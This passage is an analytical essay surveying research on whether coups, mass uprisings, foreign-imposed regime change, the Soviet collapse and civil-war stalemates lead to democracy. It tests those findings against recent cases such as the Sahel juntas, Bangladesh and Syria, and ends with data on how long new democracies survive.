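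Insiders succeeded in 76% of their coup attempts and outsiders in 29%. Insiders know more about who will support them and can coordinate more easily, but they have more to lose from a real change of regime. Albrecht and colleagues found that an outsider coup roughly doubled the likelihood of a democratic transition in the same year or the next two, while an insider coup had no significant effect.

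The evidence that outsider coups are more likely than insider coups to lead to democracy is weak. On the model's scale, the estimated effect is 0.80 for outsider coups and 0.50 for insider coups, each with a standard error of about 0.35. Only the outsider estimate is statistically significant, but the difference between the two could easily be chance. The data contain 116 democratisations in about 4,000 country-years, or just under 3% a year, so even doubling the rate leaves democratisation unlikely in any given year. Outsider coups also made a new autocracy about seven times as likely, and insider coups made one more than ten times as likely.

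### The coups since 2020

A run of coups in Africa since 2020 offers a test of these claims on cases that none of the studies' statistical analyses included.

| Country and date of coup | Leader | Mass protests beforehand? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, 2020 and 2021 | Colonel Assimi Goïta | Yes | The junta missed its own election deadlines. A 2025 law gave Goïta a renewable five-year term without a vote. |
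| Guinea, 2021 | Lieutenant Colonel Mamady Doumbouya | Yes, in 2019–20 | Doumbouya won a presidential election in December 2025. |
| Burkina Faso, twice in 2022 | Captain Ibrahim Traoré (second coup) | Limited | In 2024 the junta extended its rule by five years. |
| Niger, 2023 | General Abdourahamane Tiani | No | Tiani began a five-year term in March 2025 without an election. |
| Gabon, 2023 | General Brice Oligui Nguema | No | Oligui Nguema won a presidential election in April 2025 with more than 90% of the vote. |
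| Madagascar, October 2025 | Colonel Michael Randrianirina | Yes | The new rulers promised elections within two years. |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | General Horta N'Tam | No | The new rulers promised a one-year transition. |

Several of these coups removed elected presidents, so they are weak evidence of what happens when officers overthrow a dictator. The clearest cases against autocracies are Guinea, Gabon, and the second coups in Mali and Burkina Faso, which removed leaders whom earlier coups had installed. None of the four produced democracy within two years. Four failures would happen about 13% of the time if each coup had a 40% chance of producing democracy, and about 55% of the time at the Cold War rate of 14%. The recent record therefore favours the lower rate, but only modestly, because three of the four countries are neighbours with closely linked politics.

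Mali is a problem for the argument about mobilisation. Months of large protests preceded the 2020 coup, and the officers at first promised elections, but the country became more autocratic. Outsiders led the coups in Mali and Burkina Faso, but that did not bring pluralism either. Generals commanding the presidential guard led the juntas in Niger and Gabon, which turned out much as Albrecht and colleagues would expect.

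The theory about aid fits somewhat better. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger expelled French troops and turned to Russia for military support, so Western donors had less leverage, and none of the three had held a national election under its junta by the end of 2025. Guinea kept closer ties with the West and did hold one. Gabon also held an election, although it has oil and never depended much on aid. The coup leader won the presidency in both countries, but a researcher who asks only whether a competitive election took place within five years would probably count both as successes.

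Madagascar will be a better test than any of these. Young protesters had filled the streets for weeks before an army unit joined them, and the colonel who took over came from outside the ruling elite, so both theories predict better odds for it than for most coups. The two-year window that the Geddes team used ends in October 2027.

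## What follows a revolution or mass uprising?

People use the word "revolution" for events with very different results. In China in 1949, a guerrilla army conquered the country and rebuilt the state and society by force. In the Philippines in 1986, unarmed crowds in Manila helped drive out the dictator Ferdinand Marcos, but the army and most of the old state outlasted him. Protesters can also win concessions without overthrowing the government. In Albania, the communist leader Ramiz Alia responded to growing unrest by calling elections in 1991, which his party won.

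Armed revolutions have led to autocracies, usually long-lived ones. Unarmed uprisings have a much better record, but much of that record comes from a period of about thirty years that may be over.

### Armed revolutions

Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, define a social revolution as the violent overthrow of a regime from below, in which the old state collapses and the new rulers set out to transform society. Using the Geddes data, they counted 355 autocracies since 1900. Only 20 began in a social revolution, including those in Russia, China, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran. About 71% of the 20 lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19% of other autocracies. With so few cases, the 71% could easily be off by 20 points either way, but the gap would still be wide. The gap also remained when they controlled for income, growth, oil wealth and type of autocracy. Lachapelle,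 Levitsky and colleagues (2020), in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, had already argued the same from data on all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015.

This durability is puzzling because revolutionary governments usually start out weak. The Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside Russia's big cities in October 1917, and Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for six years without a party. Most new rulers in that position look for allies, but revolutionaries tend to make enemies by seizing property, attacking established religion or trying to spread the revolution abroad. Civil or foreign war followed 17 of the 20 revolutions.

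In Levitsky and Way's account, a government that survives such a war comes out much stronger. Its leaders stick together, because breaking ranks while the country is under attack looks like treason. Leon Trotsky, for example, pledged loyalty to Stalin's ruling group even after it had shut him out. The army is loyal too, because the revolutionaries built it and often command it. Soldiers overthrew only two of the 20 regimes, those in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau. War also gives the government an excuse and the means to destroy rival parties, landowners, religious bodies and anyone else who could organise an opposition.

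That destruction matters most for pluralism. Trade unions, churches and civic associations helped bring down dictatorships in Poland, Brazil, South Korea and the Philippines. In China and Vietnam, the revolutionaries had destroyed most such organisations or brought them under control. In Nicaragua, where the Catholic Church kept some independence, the Sandinistas gave up power after losing an election in 1990, 11 years after they had taken it. None of the other 19 regimes gave way to an elected opposition sooner.

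War can also destroy a revolutionary government, as it did in Hungary in 1919 and in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. This makes it hard to tell whether war strengthened the surviving regimes or only eliminated the weak ones. To find revolutions that failed too early to appear in the data, Levitsky and Way checked 219 autocratic leaders who held power for less than a year, and found only two. They also point to Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, where the new rulers drew back from their most radical plans, avoided a major war early on and ended up with less stable regimes, but three cases are too few to settle the question. The odds of pluralism are equally poor under either explanation, since all 20 regimes began as autocracies and most of those that survived their first years stayed autocratic for decades.

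### Unarmed uprisings

Levitsky and Way leave out the Philippines in 1986, Serbia in 2000 and Tunisia in 2011, because the state and the social order survived. The political scientist Mark Beissinger defines revolution more broadly, as a popular movement forcing an irregular change of regime, whether or not it remakes society. He calls the largely unarmed kind "urban civic revolutions", which depend on gathering huge numbers of people in a capital city and winning quickly. Such a victory leaves independent organisations standing, which is good for pluralism, but also leaves in place officers and officials who may later want their power back.

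*Promoting Peace and Democracy after Nonviolent Action Campaigns* (Pinckney, 2022) covers 72 political transitions between 1945 and 2019 that began with a nonviolent campaign. Of these, 37 (51%) ended in at least an electoral democracy and five in a fully closed autocracy. The other 30 fell in between.

Pinckney's 51% looks far better than the rate for coerced breakdowns in the Geddes data, where democracy followed fewer than one in five. Much of the difference probably comes from how the cases are sorted. Mass movements in Poland and Brazil helped bring about transitions that ended in negotiation and a vote, so Geddes and colleagues treat those exits as uncoerced. Pinckney also judges each country at the end of its transition, which may come years after the old ruler has gone. The 51% applies only to campaigns that had already broken the old regime, so it would overstate the chances of a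 protest movement that has just begun.

### Comparing peaceful and armed campaigns

The best-known evidence that peaceful protest works comes from *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the first chapter of Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, just over 100 of them mainly nonviolent. Nearly all the campaigns aimed to overthrow a regime, end an occupation or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its full goal within a year of its peak and clearly contributed to the result. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones.

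Chenoweth and Stephan attribute this mainly to the number of participants. Far more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army, and a large, varied crowd is more likely to win over people the ruler depends on. When Serbian protesters converged on Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on them. Some officers later explained that they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*, a 2025 profile of Chenoweth.

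Countries were also much more likely to be democratic five years after a peaceful campaign ended than after a violent one. This comparison uses the book's estimates as reported by Bartkowski (2017), an adviser at the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, which promotes civil resistance.

| Result of the campaign | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 57% | 6% |
| Failed | 35% | 4% |

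In the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), Chenoweth said that countries with nonviolent campaigns were about ten times more likely to become democracies within five years than countries with violent ones, whether or not the campaigns succeeded.

The bottom row of the table is a reason for caution about cause and effect. Even when campaigns failed, democracy was almost nine times as likely after a peaceful campaign as after an armed one. Peaceful pressure may work with a delay, but the countries probably also differed from the start. Those where people could organise large peaceful protests may already have been closer to democracy.

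Rasler, Thompson and Bou Nassif, in *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath*, think that comparing armed and peaceful campaigns is misleading because they differ in many ways besides tactics. Armed campaigns often involve small rebel groups in remote areas, whose members may belong to a different ethnic group from the country's rulers. Peaceful campaigns are usually urban and draw on many parts of society. Governments also respond to the two differently.

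One way to avoid this problem is to compare countries that have campaigns with countries that have none. In 2013 Mauricio Rivera Celestino and Kristian Gleditsch did so for autocracies between 1900 and 2004, using Chenoweth and Stephan's list of campaigns. They looked at each country in each year and controlled for income, the age of the regime and the share of neighbouring countries that were democratic. Nonviolent campaigns made a transition to democracy more likely, especially where many neighbours were democracies. Violent campaigns made a new autocracy more likely. According to Rasler and colleagues, Nam Kyu Kim and Alex Kroeger found much the same in a 2019 study of 233 authoritarian governments between 1950 and 2007, which added controls for the strength of civil society, the size of the army and recent multiparty elections.

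These studies adjust for the most obvious differences between countries, but they cannot rule out hidden ones. Protests, like coups, may be more common in regimes that are already crumbling.

The list of campaigns may also be missing failed peaceful movements, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it is. A peaceful movement that fizzles out is less likely to leave a record than an armed rebellion that fails after thousands of deaths. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq searched for omissions in South America and found 13, eight of them nonviolent failures. Chenoweth accepted that the list had missed some cases but questioned whether all of Lehoucq's cases met its criteria.

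Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much such gaps could matter. He reran Chenoweth and Stephan's statistical models and found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn their main result. In three of their eight models, nonviolence had no statistically significant link with success even before he added anything. But these three models control for the number of participants, which Chenoweth and Stephan think is the main reason nonviolence works. Controlling for it would therefore weaken the link even if they are right.

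Dworschak's criticism concerns whether campaigns achieve their own goals, so it does not directly undermine the findings about democracy. But Celestino and Gleditsch used the same list of campaigns, and any failures missing from it would make their results look too strong as well. Work using a different list offers the best reassurance. It found the same average link between peaceful protest and democracy, and no link for violent campaigns, but it also showed that the average is misleading.

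### The role of the army

Rasler and colleagues avoided the comparison with armed campaigns by studying only peaceful uprisings that had brought down a government. They found 36 between 1958 and 2005. For each, they rated from 0 to 5 how far the armed forces had turned against the ruler, then looked at the country's Polity score five and ten years later.

Larger crowds were associated with more democracy after five years, but had no clear effect after ten. The army's role made a clear difference only after ten years, when the predicted democracy score was about 6.4 for a country with average military involvement and 5.1, or 20% lower, for one with the most. Rasler and colleagues argue that officers who help to remove a ruler keep a say in what comes next, and that most care more about order and their own institution than about democracy. This fits the poor record of coups that senior officers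 stage to end mass protests.

But the evidence is thin. The ten-year results cover at most 31 countries, and the margin of error around the lower score, 3.4 to 6.8, includes the average. Armies were also much more likely to turn on personalist rulers, and countries that had been under personalist regimes also did badly after ten years. With so few cases, Rasler and colleagues could not separate the army's effect from that of the regime it helped to remove.

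Some of the 36 cases fit the category poorly. In Portugal, military officers acted before the crowds came out. Levitsky and Way class Iran's revolution as violent. Iran also had the largest crowds in the sample and one of the lowest democracy scores afterwards, so a huge crowd does not guarantee pluralism.

What people do after the ruler leaves seems to matter too. Pinckney used records of about 1,600 protests, strikes and other events during the 72 transitions he studied. Democracy was more likely where workers stayed active, and less likely where people turned to violence or mobilised for narrow, factional aims. Brazilian unions kept pressing their demands while politicians drafted a new constitution in the 1980s, and won a constitutional right to strike. In Thailand after 2006, two hostile camps used mass protest against each other until the army took over in 2014.

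### A thirty-year exception

The success rate of peaceful campaigns was 65% in the 1990s but has been below 34% since 2010, according to Chenoweth's figures as reported by Harvard Magazine. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) looks much further back and concludes that the period in which mass protest worked was the unusual one. Many people have instead taken the decline as a sign that something went wrong around the time of the Arab uprisings.

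The study covered all autocracies between 1900 and 2019. A transition to democracy meant a rise from below 0.4 to above it on V-Dem's electoral democracy index. Mobilisation meant a campaign with at least 1,000 participants that demanded democracy or democratic reforms, and the study included the two years after a campaign ended to allow time for an effect. It controlled for income, population and how long the country had been an autocracy.

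Earlier studies had estimated one effect for the whole period they covered, which can be misleading if the effect changed over time. Suppose that autocracies without protests always have a 2% chance of becoming democratic in a given year, and that protests raise this chance to 10% during one thirty-year stretch but make no difference at other times. If half of all the years with protests fall in that stretch, a study of the whole century will find a 6% chance with protests and a 2% chance without. This would suggest that protests triple the chance of democracy, when they actually multiplied it by five for thirty years and had no effect in the other seventy.

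Dahl and colleagues let the effect of mobilisation vary smoothly from year to year and estimated its shape from the data. They first found that a single fixed model could not describe the whole period, with the worst mismatch around 1989. They then let the effect of each factor vary over time, one factor at a time. Letting the effect of mobilisation vary improved the model far more than doing the same for income, population or the age of the regime. Finally, they re-estimated the curve on many random resamples of the data to measure its uncertainty.

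For most of the twentieth century, the estimated effect of mobilisation on democracy was small and not statistically significant. It became clearly positive in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000 and then declined. By about 2014 it was no longer statistically significant.

Crowds could unseat rulers long before the 1980s. Through most of the century, mass mobilisation was associated with a higher chance that a leader would lose power, and from 1945 until the mid-1990s it was also associated with more coup attempts. Another autocrat usually took over. Since about 2010, mass protest has had no detectable link even with the removal of leaders, so today's autocrats seem safer from crowds than those of the Cold War.

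The pattern does not depend on a few famous cases. When Dahl and colleagues recoded random successes from the peak years as failures, they had to change more than 20 before the peak noticeably flattened. Removing most of the decline after 2010 would require recoding about ten failures from that period as successes. The curve also looked similar with Chenoweth and Stephan's data, with a looser definition of democratic change, and with any one region left out.

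The evidence for the rise in the 1980s is stronger than the evidence for the later decline, which rests on only a few years of data. The campaigns of 2018 and 2019 had little time to produce a democracy before the data ended. "No detectable effect" could also mean a modest effect that is too small to detect with so few cases. Still, a forecaster should not assume that the success rate of the 1990s applies today.

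### Why did protest work so well for a time?

An explanation has to account for the poor results both before 1980 and after 2010. Social media, for example, cannot be the main cause, because protests also seldom led to democracy in the 1950s, before it existed. Dahl and colleagues tested several other ideas by checking whether the trends matched.

| Possible explanation | What Dahl and colleagues found |
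|---|---|
| Protests used to happen in richer autocracies | Autocracies with protests were on average poorer than the rest in the 1980s and 1990s, and richer in the 2010s |
| Protests moved to harder regions, such as the Middle East | Leaving out the Middle East and North Africa, or Europe, hardly changes the pattern |
| Movements became smaller | Average size fell during the successful period and rose after 2010 |
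| Movements drew on fewer social groups | Fewer groups took part during the successful period |
| Movements lost their organised leadership | Coordinated leadership became rarer during the successful period and more common after 2010 |
| Rulers became more violent | In autocracies with protests, repression fell from 0.54 in the 1990s to 0.45 in the 2010s, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Rulers tightened their legal control of civic groups | In autocracies with protests, control rose slightly, from 0.48 in the 1990s to 0.51 in the 2010s |

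Most of these trends move in the opposite direction from what the explanations predict. The evidence against the last explanation is weaker than Dahl and colleagues suggest, because control of civic groups was a little tighter in the 2010s than in the 1990s, when protest worked best. The repression scores also describe whole countries, so they could fail to reflect a ruler's harsh treatment of one movement if he treats most people mildly.

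The two remaining explanations are harder to measure. The first is that protest leads to democracy when the generals, officials and party bosses around the ruler decide that real elections are their best option. Often they can remove the leader and keep the system instead. After mass protests in Sudan, the army removed Omar al-Bashir in 2019 and promised a transition to democracy, then seized full control in 2021. In Bahrain, the ruling group held together.

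The other explanation is international. In the 1980s the United States pressed Marcos to hold an early election and later withdrew its support, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms weakened communist parties across eastern Europe. The end of the Cold War then made Western governments more willing to press for elections, as it also did in the case of coups. Since then, worries about terrorism have made them more tolerant of friendly autocrats, and China has offered rulers money and diplomatic support without asking for elections. The timing fits well, but Dahl and colleagues offer this explanation as a suggestion that still needs testing.

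Chenoweth's list of causes overlaps with theirs. It includes rulers purging disloyal officers, bringing in foreign forces or mercenaries, and learning from one another, as well as movements relying too much on street demonstrations. If soldiers and police are now less likely to change sides, that would explain why crowds remove fewer leaders, but not why so few democracies followed when crowds did remove leaders before 1980.

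### Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Nepal

Protesters have recently forced out three South Asian leaders, which seems at first to contradict the idea that mass protest has lost its power. In July 2022, during an economic collapse, Sri Lankan protesters occupied the residence of President Gotabaya Rajapaksa, who fled the country and resigned. In August 2024, Sheikh Hasina, who had ruled Bangladesh for 15 years, fled to India after security forces killed hundreds of people but failed to end student-led protests. In September 2025, young Nepalis angry about corruption and a ban on social media forced out Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli within two days of the first deaths at the protests.

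These cases stand out because the protesters won. Any estimate of how often mass protests succeed must also count failures such as Belarus in 2020 and Iran in 2022. Sri Lanka and Nepal are also poor tests of whether protest brings democracy, because both already had competitive elections. Their uprisings removed leaders but left the constitutional order in place. Sri Lanka's parliament chose a replacement from the old political class, and in 2024 voters elected Anura Kumara Dissanayake, a left-wing outsider. In Nepal, a former chief justice led a caretaker government until the election of March 2026, when the Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, won.

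Bangladesh is the key test of whether an uprising can produce lasting pluralism. Hasina had won a series of elections that the main opposition either boycotted or called rigged. The army did not protect her from the uprising or keep power for itself, and the economist Muhammad Yunus led an interim government. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, Hasina's old rival, won a multiparty election in February 2026. Her party, the Awami League, is one of the country's two largest, but it could not take part because the interim government had banned its activities. Unless the Awami League or another strong opposition can compete next time, the uprising may have done little more than change which party dominates.

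## What follows defeat in war, occupation or the collapse of an empire?

Foreign powers sometimes bring down an autocracy by invading and removing the ruler, as American forces did in Iraq in 2003, or by ceasing to protect a client, as the Soviet Union did in eastern Europe in 1989. Regime change by foreign force has rarely produced lasting pluralism. The Soviet retreat did so in many countries, but mostly in those closest to western Europe.

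### Regime change by foreign force

*Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013) tests whether outsiders can create democracy by force. It covers cases in which one government forcibly removed the effective leader of another state that stayed formally sovereign. Peceny's review of the study (*Article Review 26*, 2014) reports 107 such cases between 1816 and 2003. The statistical tests use 70 cases from the twentieth century.

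Weak, poor states are the easiest to overthrow and seldom become democratic anyway, so a low success rate might reflect only which states interveners choose. To allow for this, Monten and Downes compared the targets with states that had similar domestic conditions but no imposed change. On average, the targets democratized little more than those states and were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. International Security's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, a policy brief on the research, adds that democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones.

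Results were worst when the intervener removed a leader and left the rest of the regime alone. A ruler who owes his position to a foreign power often has few supporters at home, so he has good reason to avoid a fair election. Interveners who sponsored elections or built other democratic institutions seemed to do better, but the evidence for this weakened when Monten and Downes compared similar countries. Such efforts helped mainly in countries that were already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government.

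Two cases from 2026 fit the pattern so far. In January the United States seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but the regime stayed in power under a more pliant president, according to Al Majalla's *Why regime change in Iran is unlikely*. The US-Israeli operation against Iran the following month aimed partly to overthrow the Islamic Republic (Jackson 2026, *An Unlearned Lesson*). The operation killed the supreme leader, but the ruling elite seems to have survived.

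The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington that opposes such interventions, reports that only three of the 28 American cases in Monten and Downes's data (11%) led to a lasting democracy. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 28%. The data also include the overthrow of elected governments in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973, so the figure is not quite the chance that democracy follows when foreigners topple a dictator. Still, it should temper hopes that a state with a decisive lead in AI would use it to spread democracy.

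Peceny thinks a different choice of cases might have given a more hopeful result. The data leave out interventions to settle civil wars, such as the one that led to the Dayton Accords in Bosnia in 1995, though several countries became consolidated democracies after UN peacekeeping missions. They also leave out American pressure on friendly autocrats, as in El Salvador in the 1980s. But they omit failures too, such as US support for the rebels who lost Angola's civil war, so he suspects that including both would leave the result about the same.

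Economist Writing Every Day's *Liberal Democratic Institutions Generally Improve After US Military Intervention (Post-Cold War)* makes a more optimistic case, citing large gains in Bosnia and Kosovo. The post acknowledges that it cannot show what would have happened without American intervention. This is a serious gap because much of eastern Europe became more democratic in the same period.

Regime change can also lead to civil war. More than 40% of target states had one within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an excerpt from an essay by Downes. Some of these countries would probably have had one anyway. But in *Catastrophic Success*, a book covering two centuries of cases, Downes (2023) concludes that imposed regime change raises the risk of civil war and makes later leaders more likely to lose power violently.

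### Why West Germany and Japan mislead

West Germany and Japan are the best-known successes, but both were unusual. They were industrial countries with capable civil services and little ethnic or linguistic diversity, and Germany had been a democracy from 1919 to 1933. The Allies defeated them completely, disbanded their armies and governed them for years. Countries that overthrow a foreign leader have rarely made a comparable effort afterwards. France, Belgium and the Netherlands are even weaker evidence that outsiders can create democracy, because the Allies were restoring democracies that the German occupation had interrupted.

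James Dobbins and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation argue that the time, troops and money an intervener commits matter more than local conditions. The political scientist David Edelstein points instead to the Soviet threat, which gave Germans and Japanese a reason to accept American troops and gave the United States a reason to stay.

Germany's earlier history suggests that good local conditions are not enough for democracy to last. The country was already industrial and fairly homogeneous in 1918, when defeat brought down the monarchy, but the democracy that followed lasted only 14 years. Iraq suggests that outside effort is not enough either. By one estimate the war cost the United States more than $4.5 trillion, yet after a decade Freedom House, which rates political rights, scored Iraq as barely more democratic than before the invasion. Two countries are too few to prove the point,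 but they fit Monten and Downes's finding that building institutions works only where conditions are favourable.

### The communist collapse

The end of Soviet power is the closest thing to a natural experiment on abrupt transitions. Between 1989 and 1991, countries with similar one-party systems and planned economies lost the same protector, ideology and trading partner. Brownlee notes in *Portents of Pluralism* that the end of the Soviet Union produced several new democracies, but also more than a dozen regimes with marked autocratic tendencies.

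Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia held competitive elections within about a year after communist rule began to break down. In Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, the local communist leaders became presidents of independent states and ruled until they died. Belarus held a competitive election in 1994, but the winner, Alexander Lukashenko, then dismantled the limits on his power.

The political scientist Michael McFaul explained the difference between post-communist countries by the balance of power inside each one. Opponents of communism wrote democratic rules where they were clearly stronger, but where the old rulers were stronger, they wrote rules that kept themselves in charge. This explanation is plausible but comes close to restating the outcome, because it doesn't explain why the opposition was strong in Poland and weak in Uzbekistan.

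Nearness to the European Union can help explain why governments in central and eastern Europe stuck to democratic rules. In 1993 the EU offered countries in the region membership on condition that they had stable democratic institutions. In 1997 it left Slovakia out of the first round of negotiations because of the government's treatment of its opponents. An opposition coalition took power after the 1998 election, and Slovakia joined in 2004. But Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had already held free elections by the time the EU made its offer, so the prospect of membership doesn't explain why they adopted democratic rules in the first place.

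Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way proposed a broader explanation based on linkage, the density of a country's ties to the United States and the EU through trade, travel, migration, education, media and contacts between organisations. Where ties are dense, news of a rigged election spreads quickly, opposition parties can find money and allies abroad, and many business people and officials stand to lose if the country becomes isolated. Levitsky and Way distinguish linkage from leverage, which is a government's vulnerability to Western pressure. A poor country that depends on aid may have to hold an election, but without linkage, outsiders often lose interest once the vote is over. Central Asian rulers faced little pressure of either kind.

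Linkage fits the geographic pattern well, but it is hard to test because the countries nearest to western Europe also differed from the rest in other ways. They tended to be richer, and most had come under communist rule only in the 1940s, while much of the Soviet Union had been communist since around 1920. With perhaps thirty countries and several overlapping differences, nobody can measure precisely how much each one mattered. Belarus borders Poland, Lithuania and Latvia but is not democratic, so location does not guarantee democracy.

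Western influence also encouraged rulers to imitate democracy. Levitsky and Way noted in 2002 that the Soviet collapse gave weaker states strong reasons to adopt democracy's formal institutions, and many rulers responded by holding real but unfair elections. Brownlee studied what became of such regimes, using data on 158 autocracies between 1975 and 2004. Autocracies in which the opposition had won a reasonable share of the vote were no more likely than others to fall, but democracy was more likely to follow when they did. Unfair elections do not seem to have weakened rulers much, but they may have helped opposition parties survive until a crisis came.

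### Crises bring regimes down, and neighbours affect what comes next

Democracy tends to spread in regional waves. Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014) argue in *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves* that the usual explanation, diffusion, in which people see their neighbours win democracy and demand it too, is only partly right. Most earlier studies tested whether a country with democratic neighbours was more likely to democratise, regardless of when those neighbours had become democracies, so they cannot explain why transitions cluster in time. Under that test, Mexico's transition in 2000 counts as evidence of diffusion from the United States, which had been a democracy for some two centuries.

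Dictators can also learn from their neighbours. After the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt fell in 2011, protest spread across the region much more easily than democracy did, and the governments of Libya and Syria turned to harsher repression.

Houle and colleagues studied 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004. They estimated separately what made a regime collapse and what made a democracy, rather than another autocracy, replace it, which other studies had combined. Their model accounts for the fact that regimes that collapse are not a random sample of autocracies. Economic crises were the main cause of collapse, which makes sense because a ruler short of money has less to spend on supporters and police. Democracies elsewhere, especially nearby, mainly affected which type of regime came next.

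An invented example shows why it matters to separate the chance that an autocracy collapses from the chance that democracy follows. The autocracy has a 4% chance of collapse in a normal year and an 8% chance in an economic slump. Democracy follows 30% of collapses if most neighbours are autocracies and 60% if most are democracies.

| Neighbours | Economy | Chance of collapse | Chance of a new democracy | Chance of a new autocracy |
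|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly autocracies | Normal | 4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Mostly autocracies | Slump | 8% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Mostly democracies | Normal | 4% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Mostly democracies | Slump | 8% | 4.8% | 3.2% |

A slump doubles the chance of both a new democracy and a new autocracy. Democratic neighbours also double the chance of a new democracy, but they lower the chance of a new autocracy. A researcher who counted only democratisations would miss this difference.

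Causation could also run the other way, since a collapsing regime may wreck the economy. Houle and colleagues dealt with this by using rainfall, which affects harvests but no dictator controls. This is a sensible check, though a drought might also cause unrest in ways that have little to do with economic growth, such as pushing hungry farmers into the cities.

The theory fits the communist collapse only partly. Stagnant economies had weakened the regimes of eastern Europe, but those regimes fell in 1989 mainly because Moscow would no longer use force to save them. The aftermath fits the theory's second step, since democracy did best in countries close to the established democracies of western Europe.

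### Civil wars that nobody wins

Michael Miller found that civil wars led to democracy mostly when they ended in stalemate. This is probably because neither army can destroy the other, and each side keeps enough fighters to punish a broken promise, so sharing power may be better for both than continuing the war. After an outright victory, the winner has the only army and can write the rules alone, as most of the revolutionary governments of the twentieth century did.

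El Salvador's civil war ended in stalemate. In November 1989 left-wing guerrillas fought their way into the capital. They failed to start a popular uprising but showed that the army could not defeat them, even with large amounts of American aid. The 1992 peace agreement cut the army in half, replaced the old police and let the guerrillas become a political party. That party lost three presidential elections, then won in 2009 and took office peacefully. Pluralism had lasted more than 25 years when Nayib Bukele was elected president. He has since concentrated power, and in 2025 his allies in parliament abolished presidential term limits.

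Rwanda's civil war ended in July 1994, when the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front defeated the government and stopped the genocide. Its commander, Paul Kagame, has been president since 2000 and officially won 99% of the vote in 2024. Rwanda also shows how badly power-sharing can fail. The two sides had signed an agreement in 1993 to govern together, but extremists in the government camp destroyed it by organising the genocide.

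The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft has argued that rebel victories have a better long-term record than most people assume, and that negotiated settlements are more likely than victories to break down into renewed war because they leave both sides able to fight. The same ability that protects pluralism after a stalemate therefore also makes another war more likely. An even balance doesn't always lead to stable democracy in peacetime either. In McFaul's account, some of the post-communist countries where neither side dominated, including Russia, became unstable partial democracies.

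### Syria since December 2024

Syria is now the most important test. In December 2024 rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, a former al-Qaeda militant, overthrew Bashar al-Assad, whose family had ruled for more than fifty years. Based on most of the evidence, another autocracy was likely. The regime was personalist, it fell by force after a long civil war, the winners took the capital outright, and few of Syria's neighbours are democracies.

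Syria's new parliament met for the first time in July 2026. Regional electoral colleges chose two thirds of its 210 members, and Sharaa appointed the rest. It can pass laws, but the government does not need its confidence to stay in office, according to The Straits Times' *New Syrian Parliament meets for first time in Damascus* (2026). Officials say a general election was impossible because the war had displaced millions and left no reliable voter rolls. Sharaa says he supports holding one when conditions allow. Critics say the system gives him too much control over who sits in parliament.

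Armed rivals to the government are also disappearing. The Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led army that had controlled much of the north-east, dissolved in the summer of 2026, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported. This lowers the risk of another war but removes one of the few groups that could have forced Sharaa to share power. In July, the mainly Druze province of Sweida was still outside government control, and its three seats in parliament were empty. Clashes there a year earlier had killed about 1,700 people.

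Sharaa was still president in late November, when a new member of parliament took the oath in front of him, according to a state news agency report (Ibrahim, 2026, *Before President al-Sharaa, People’s Assembly member takes constitutional oath*). ANHA, a Kurdish agency with a stake in the dispute, reported in *Syria’s permanent constitution* (2026) that the authorities had not named a committee to write the permanent constitution or set a timetable for it. Parliament's term runs for 30 months and is renewable, so Syrians may not vote in a general election before 2029. If they do get to vote, the test will be whether Sharaa's opponents can organise freely and take office if they win.

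## How long do new democracies last?

Even if Syrians elect their government freely, their new democracy may not last. Egypt's lasted about a year after the 2012 election, while Mali's lasted about two decades after the 1991 coup. Both countries would count equally in a tally of transitions, though only Mali's democracy lasted ten years.

Researchers usually measure survival with a hazard rate, the chance that a democracy that has survived to the start of a year will break down during that year. If the rate stays constant, the share surviving after n years is (1 − rate)ⁿ. A 4% yearly risk leaves about 66% of democracies after ten years, and an 8% risk leaves about 43%. Half would have broken down after about 17 years at the lower rate and about eight at the higher one.

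### Before and after the Cold War

It is not clear that democracies have become safer since the Cold War. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, estimated how the risk of breakdown changed after 1989, controlling for income, economic growth, the age of the democracy, earlier breakdowns and the politics of neighbouring countries. The result depended on the data set. The last column of this table applies these estimates to a democracy that would have faced a 4% yearly risk before 1990.

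| Data set | Risk after 1989, as a multiple of the earlier risk | Implied ten-year survival, up or down from 66% |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | 0.51 | 81% |
| Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy | 0.58 | 79% |
| V-Dem | 1.12 | 63% |
| Freedom House | 1.22 | 61% |

None of the four estimates is statistically distinguishable from no change. They also cover democracies of all ages, so they are only a rough guide to new ones.

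The way democracies end has changed more clearly. On every measure Treisman used, breakdowns by coup have become rarer and are now less common than takeovers by elected leaders. Treisman attributes this shift to a sharp fall in coups, since the rate of takeovers was not unusually high by historical standards.

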